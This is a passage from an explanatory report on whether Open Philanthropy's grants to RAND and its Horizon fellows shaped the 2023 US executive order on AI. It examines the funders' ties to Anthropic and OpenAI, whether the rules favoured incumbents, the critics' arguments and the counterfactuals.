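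Politico had made a more careful case in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order. Much of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main deputies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

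Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write laws in which their backers had a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff in Congress through a foundation that looked independent.

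Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 is more ambiguous. In it, the foundation said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants were not expected to hold any particular worldview.

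The fellows connect Open Philanthropy only weakly to the executive order. In Politico's account, the fellows closest to rule-making worked in Congress, while White House officials wrote the order. Some fellows were at the Department of Homeland Security, which helped develop the order's national security provisions, but no published evidence connects any of them to the text. RAND had a more direct connection to the White House. Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan had all worked in the same small part of it, and they knew one another before RAND received any of the 2023 gifts. Matheny and Buchanan had both come from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded earlier, so its money had played a part in their careers.

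The most awkward evidence for RAND to explain is an email Alstott sent on 19 April 2023 to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. That same day, Matheny suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing AI developers and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to Politico, he stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was not final.

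That is a normal reason to hold back a draft, but a draft that has reached 40 congressional staff can already affect policy. The email also casts some doubt on RAND's account of itself as an organisation that responds to requests. Some of the staff may have asked for the plan, but it seems unlikely that all 40 did, and nobody at RAND said they had. The email is about Congress and licensing, not the White House and reporting, so it does not settle who first approached whom about the order. But it makes it easier to believe the anonymous researcher's charge that RAND was recommending policies as well as helping officials with theirs.

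### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

In his 2024 letter, Cruz wrote that RAND had personal and financial connections to both companies. The table shows the main links at the time of the order, including those of three people he did not name.

| Person | Role at RAND or Open Philanthropy | Link to an AI company in October 2023 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder of Open Philanthropy | Investor in Anthropic since 2021 | Moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
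| Luke Muehlhauser | Recommended the 2023 AI gifts to RAND | One of Anthropic's four directors | Left the board in 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its director of AI strategy | Husband of Anthropic's president; OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021 | Joined Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny | RAND's chief executive | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Left the trust in December 2023 |
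| Tasha McCauley | Adjunct senior management scientist at RAND | OpenAI director | Left the board in November 2023 |

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any profit from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. He and Tuna later gave up their stake in the company. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article reporting that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit that their spokesman would not name. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the stake would have been worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz had also been a board observer, so he could attend board meetings but not vote.

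The transfer came more than a year after the order, so it could not remove a conflict that existed in 2023. The 2023 pledge is more relevant, but it covered only personal profit. If Anthropic did well, Moskovitz would still have more to spend on the causes he had chosen, and he also cared about the company for reasons other than money. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said in 2026, and he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. He said this on the day Anthropic was selling shares, which counts against the view that he was protecting an investment.

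Muehlhauser's position has had less attention but raises a harder question. He recommended both 2023 AI gifts to RAND, and by October of that year he was on Anthropic's board. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But directors have legal duties to a company even if they own none of it, and Anthropic was one of the few companies RAND's proposals would plainly affect.

Anthropic's board also chose the first members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after a search that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says took a year. If Muehlhauser was a director at the time, he helped choose Matheny for the trust while recommending millions of dollars for Matheny to spend at RAND. The foundation has since acknowledged, in Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and that these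 ties can create real or apparent conflicts.

The trust's five initial members had no financial interest in Anthropic and were to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The aim was for some directors to answer to people with no reason to put profit first. Anthropic announced Matheny's appointment on 19 September 2023. Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee" and said his role on the trust had gone through a conflict-of-interest review.

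Cruz's letter of September 2024 describes Matheny as a current member of the trust because Cruz had relied on the original announcement. Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a notice from Anthropic. Readers quoted the notice when discussing Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

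Despite his mistake, Matheny still had a conflict of interest, because he was a trustee for at least the last six weeks before Biden signed the order. He knew then that RAND was helping to write rules for a company whose directors he would help to choose. He left the month Politico revealed RAND's role, although the notice does not mention the article. In his favour, he could not make money from the position, and the trust seems not to have appointed anyone to the board until 2024, after he left.

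The link to OpenAI through McCauley is much weaker. Cruz gave no evidence that she had worked on the order, and an adjunct post at RAND can involve very little work. She left OpenAI's board after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days. Her falling-out with the company's management makes it unlikely that she was acting for its commercial interests.

The foundation's own links to OpenAI were older. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine pointed out that the money was a grant for safety work and did not buy shares. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By 2023 these links were evidence of past ties more than of a current common interest, and Moskovitz had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as the company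 became more commercial.

### Did the rules favour those companies?

Cruz wrote that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had told Politico how licensing might do this. A company like OpenAI can afford lawyers and safety testers but a start-up may not be able to, so requiring both to obtain a licence could keep the start-up out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made a similar argument about any limit on who may work on "risky" AI.

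Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models put costs only on companies that already have vast resources. Smaller developers, whose models are less dangerous, would gain an advantage because they would not have to comply.

Who is right depends on how high the threshold is and what a company has to do once it crosses it. Raji's argument is strong if the threshold is low and the licence is expensive. But Section 4.2 required no licence, its threshold was above virtually every model in use, and even a fairly small company could have managed the reporting. A start-up that trained a model with a tenth of the threshold amount of computing did not have to report anything, while Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose their plans, their security and their test results to the government.

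A better argument that the order helped the companies is that they had already promised in July to test their models for most of the same dangers, so it added little to their commitments but required the same reports from rivals that had made no such promise. Companies often welcome such rules. The benefit was probably small, though, because the order did not require anyone to run tests during its interim phase, and the other developers near the threshold were mostly very large companies such as Google.

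The complaint applies much more to what RAND's leaders wanted than to the order Biden signed. Matheny and Alstott both favoured licensing, and so did Muehlhauser. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many in the movement think AI is safer in the hands of a few closely watched companies. He said they are therefore not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. Policies based on that view can make incumbents richer even if the people who hold it are sincere.

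But the companies disagreed about licences. Altman had urged Congress to adopt them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners". If RAND was working for Anthropic's commercial benefit, it was promoting a policy that one of Anthropic's founders had publicly rejected.

Export controls on AI chips match the company's wishes more closely. The Washington Examiner noted that Buchanan had helped design the controls, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with American ones. However, the Biden administration imposed them in rules separate from the executive order, and they helped all the leading American developers, not just the one in which Moskovitz had invested.

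Some campaigners think Coefficient Giving is too kind to Anthropic. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused the foundation of refusing to fund her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. By November 2026, however, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, was describing an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

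### Did catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Raji told Politico that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has little patience for technology policy and may take only one serious look at AI, so time spent on extinction leaves less for other problems. Some critics suspect that the focus on extinction suits the industry, since rules on privacy or copyright would cost AI companies money immediately.

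Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that he thought the people warning of existential threats were sincere, but he wondered why so few of them also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. An anonymous researcher on AI and biosecurity complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over" establishing whether the risk existed.

Hiday replied for RAND that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that evidence about catastrophes will inevitably be limited before one has happened. He said people had also called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative, and that when COVID arrived, the foundation wished it had done more. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), Tuna accepted that bias and lost jobs deserve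 attention, but thought her foundation could contribute more on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

The text of the order gives the critics only limited support. It covers present harms involving bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and Section 4.2 takes up only a few pages of a very long document.

The critics can point out, however, that officials left out harm to society, including bias, when they turned the companies' July commitments into the interim reporting duty. The compulsory part of the order therefore covered weapons, hacking and self-replication but not discrimination.

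The law that officials used probably explains this better than RAND's funding does. It was a statute about defence production, and officials had trouble connecting it even to biological weapons. A demand for data on biased hiring software would have been much harder to defend in court. RAND may still have had an indirect effect if Matheny's proposal led officials to that law.

### Changing minds or choosing them

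A donor can influence advice by getting experts to say something they do not believe, or by paying for the work of experts who already agree with the donor. RAND's denials are mostly about the first. Hiday told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis", and no evidence contradicts him. RAND's study of chatbots and biological attacks, which the foundation probably helped fund, supports his claim.

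The closest thing to direct testimony that Open Philanthropy's money has changed research comes from outside RAND. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has received a lot of money from the foundation. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, she claimed that her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to describe problems as potential global catastrophes, explicitly to win more grants.

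A spokesperson for the centre said that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never paid it to work on existential risks. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a centre with a long-standing interest in pandemics could still learn to emphasise the worst ones when it applies for money. But Connell also calls effective altruism a cult, and nobody else in the article corroborates what she said about her superiors.

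If she is right, the donor did not have to ask for anything, because managers guessed what it wanted. The same could happen at RAND. Matheny was free to spend the gifts as he liked, but he would still have known what kind of work had attracted them.

Systematic comparisons in medicine have found that company-funded drug trials tend to favour the company's product more than independent trials do. Such comparisons are possible because many trials test similar products in similar ways. RAND's AI research can't be compared this way, because it consists of a few reports on different questions and RAND does not say which donors paid for each. Open Philanthropy was also not selling a product. The medical evidence is a good reason to be suspicious of sponsored findings in general, but it does not show that RAND's are biased.

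A funder can shape policy more easily by choosing which experts to support, without pressuring any of them. Suppose ten experts think AI could cause a catastrophe and ten think the danger is exaggerated. If a foundation pays the first ten to work in Washington and nobody pays the others, officials will mostly hear one side, even if every expert is honest. Hanson thought something like this had happened. He said plenty of people in technology disagreed with the effective altruists but had no funding or organisations to make their case.

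Hanson exaggerated, since technology investors who wanted less regulation were also becoming active. Civil rights groups worried about AI's present harms were organising too, and had held a briefing in Congress that September. But the foundation has conceded much of the point about philanthropic funding for AI safety. In 2025, Transformer reported, it said that it held "a concentrated share" of such funding and urged other donors to correct its blind spots.

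Every foundation selects grantees this way, and it is not corrupt. A donor that cares about malaria funds people who want to fight malaria. But few people doubt that malaria is a serious problem, whereas experts disagreed about how much weight governments should give to the dangers Open Philanthropy feared most.

### The case for RAND and its donor

The defenders first point out that officials had to write rules for a technology few of them understood, and that some asked people who did. Even critics of the foundation's network told Politico that it had grown mainly because Washington lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said that ideally every office would have its own permanent experts, not least so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

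Outside funding of government expertise was also not new. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science place fellows in Congress as well. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid some staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies at the time. He also chaired the national commission on AI, on which Matheny had sat. These precedents are a good answer to the charge that RAND's donor was uniquely improper, but they do little to answer Venkatasubramanian, who thought Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Schmidt and objected to both.

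The defenders can also say that the money was no secret. Politico's October article reported the amounts of the April gift and a $10 million biosecurity gift it dated to May, and explained that Matheny could spend both as he chose. Hiday discussed the money on the record. Any official who followed the news could therefore have known about more than $15 million of it before Biden signed the order, though not about the second AI gift. The public did not know that RAND was helping to write the order.

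RAND has hundreds of clients and donors besides Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 3% of its revenue. It would lose far more from a reputation for selling its conclusions than it could gain from one foundation. This argument is persuasive for RAND as a whole, but less so for the small group working on AI policy, for whom Open Philanthropy was probably a major source of income.

Hardly anyone in this dispute doubts that the effective altruists are sincere. Bordelon, the Politico reporter, told Schreckinger that even critics regard most of them as true believers. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, pointed out that Open Philanthropy began building its network nearly ten years earlier, when almost nobody in Washington was interested in the subject. There were hardly any profits from AI at the time, so protecting them seems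 an unlikely motive.

### Did RAND's positions change after the first gift?

Matheny's opinions did not shift much after the money arrived in April 2023, which suggests that it did not buy them. In March he had already told the Senate that the government should consider regulating AI and tracking the powerful hardware behind it. He made his detailed proposals on 19 April. The exact date of the gift is unknown, but Alstott had circulated his licensing plan to dozens of congressional staff by 19 April, so he must have been working on it for some time. Both men had been at RAND since 2022.

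One of RAND's proposals later became less strict. Matheny wanted owners to report any cluster of 1,000 AI chips, but in September Alstott raised the figure to 10,000, which would have exempted many smaller companies and universities. A donor who feared AI had no obvious reason to pay for that change, and neither did one who wanted to burden Anthropic's smaller competitors.

The timing is imperfect evidence, because people can adjust to a donor before a cheque arrives. Matheny may have been discussing the April gift for months. He had also depended on the same foundation at CSET since 2019, so March 2023 does not show what he thought before he had any connection to its money. His years at IARPA came before that connection, and in his 2017 talk he already named AI as a subject for research on catastrophic risk. He did not propose regulating it then, but hardly anyone in government did.

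RAND changed more than its chief executive did. The decisive change was probably his arrival in July 2022, nine months before the first gift. The board had hired a man with strong concerns about catastrophic technology, and he and Alstott both came from the White House before the money arrived, so the gifts enlarged a programme that RAND's leaders already wanted.

### Would officials have had the same advice anyway?

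If Open Philanthropy had given RAND nothing in 2023, Matheny and Alstott would still have worked there, and Buchanan would still have known them. Officials would also have had the July commitments, the frontier AI paper and Commerce's long experience of industry surveys, and could probably have drafted something like Section 4.2 from those.

Matheny had other unrestricted money, so Open Philanthropy may not have paid for any of RAND's work on the order. But without Open Philanthropy's gifts, he would have had a smaller team and less freedom to lend it to the White House at short notice, so RAND might have helped less.

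If the foundation had never funded any work on AI, much more than the RAND gifts would have been missing. By late 2025 it had spent more than $580 million building up research into catastrophic AI risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. CSET would not have existed in the same form, and Matheny could not have hired Buchanan from it. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, would have had less money for its work on advanced AI, and Horizon might never have started.

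Berger himself has argued for that larger influence. In a 2024 blog post about the response to ChatGPT, he wrote that without the foundation's grantees, fewer people who knew about AI would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act". Foundations have an incentive to exaggerate what their grants achieve, and he was not writing about RAND alone. Still, if Open Philanthropy takes credit for faster policy, its defenders can hardly say the money made no difference. Berger did not claim, however, that the grants led officials to adopt views they would otherwise have rejected.

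Speed mattered because the reporting duty lasted less than a year before Trump revoked the order. If the White House had needed another six months to write Section 4.2, it would have had little time to collect reports.

Without the foundation, officials would still have lacked neutral advice, because they would have turned to the AI companies, universities and experts paid by other rich men with views on technology, such as Schmidt. In 2022, a year before the first gift to RAND, Winters proposed that Congress pay for enough expertise inside the government that officials would not have to rely on outsiders with conflicts of interest.
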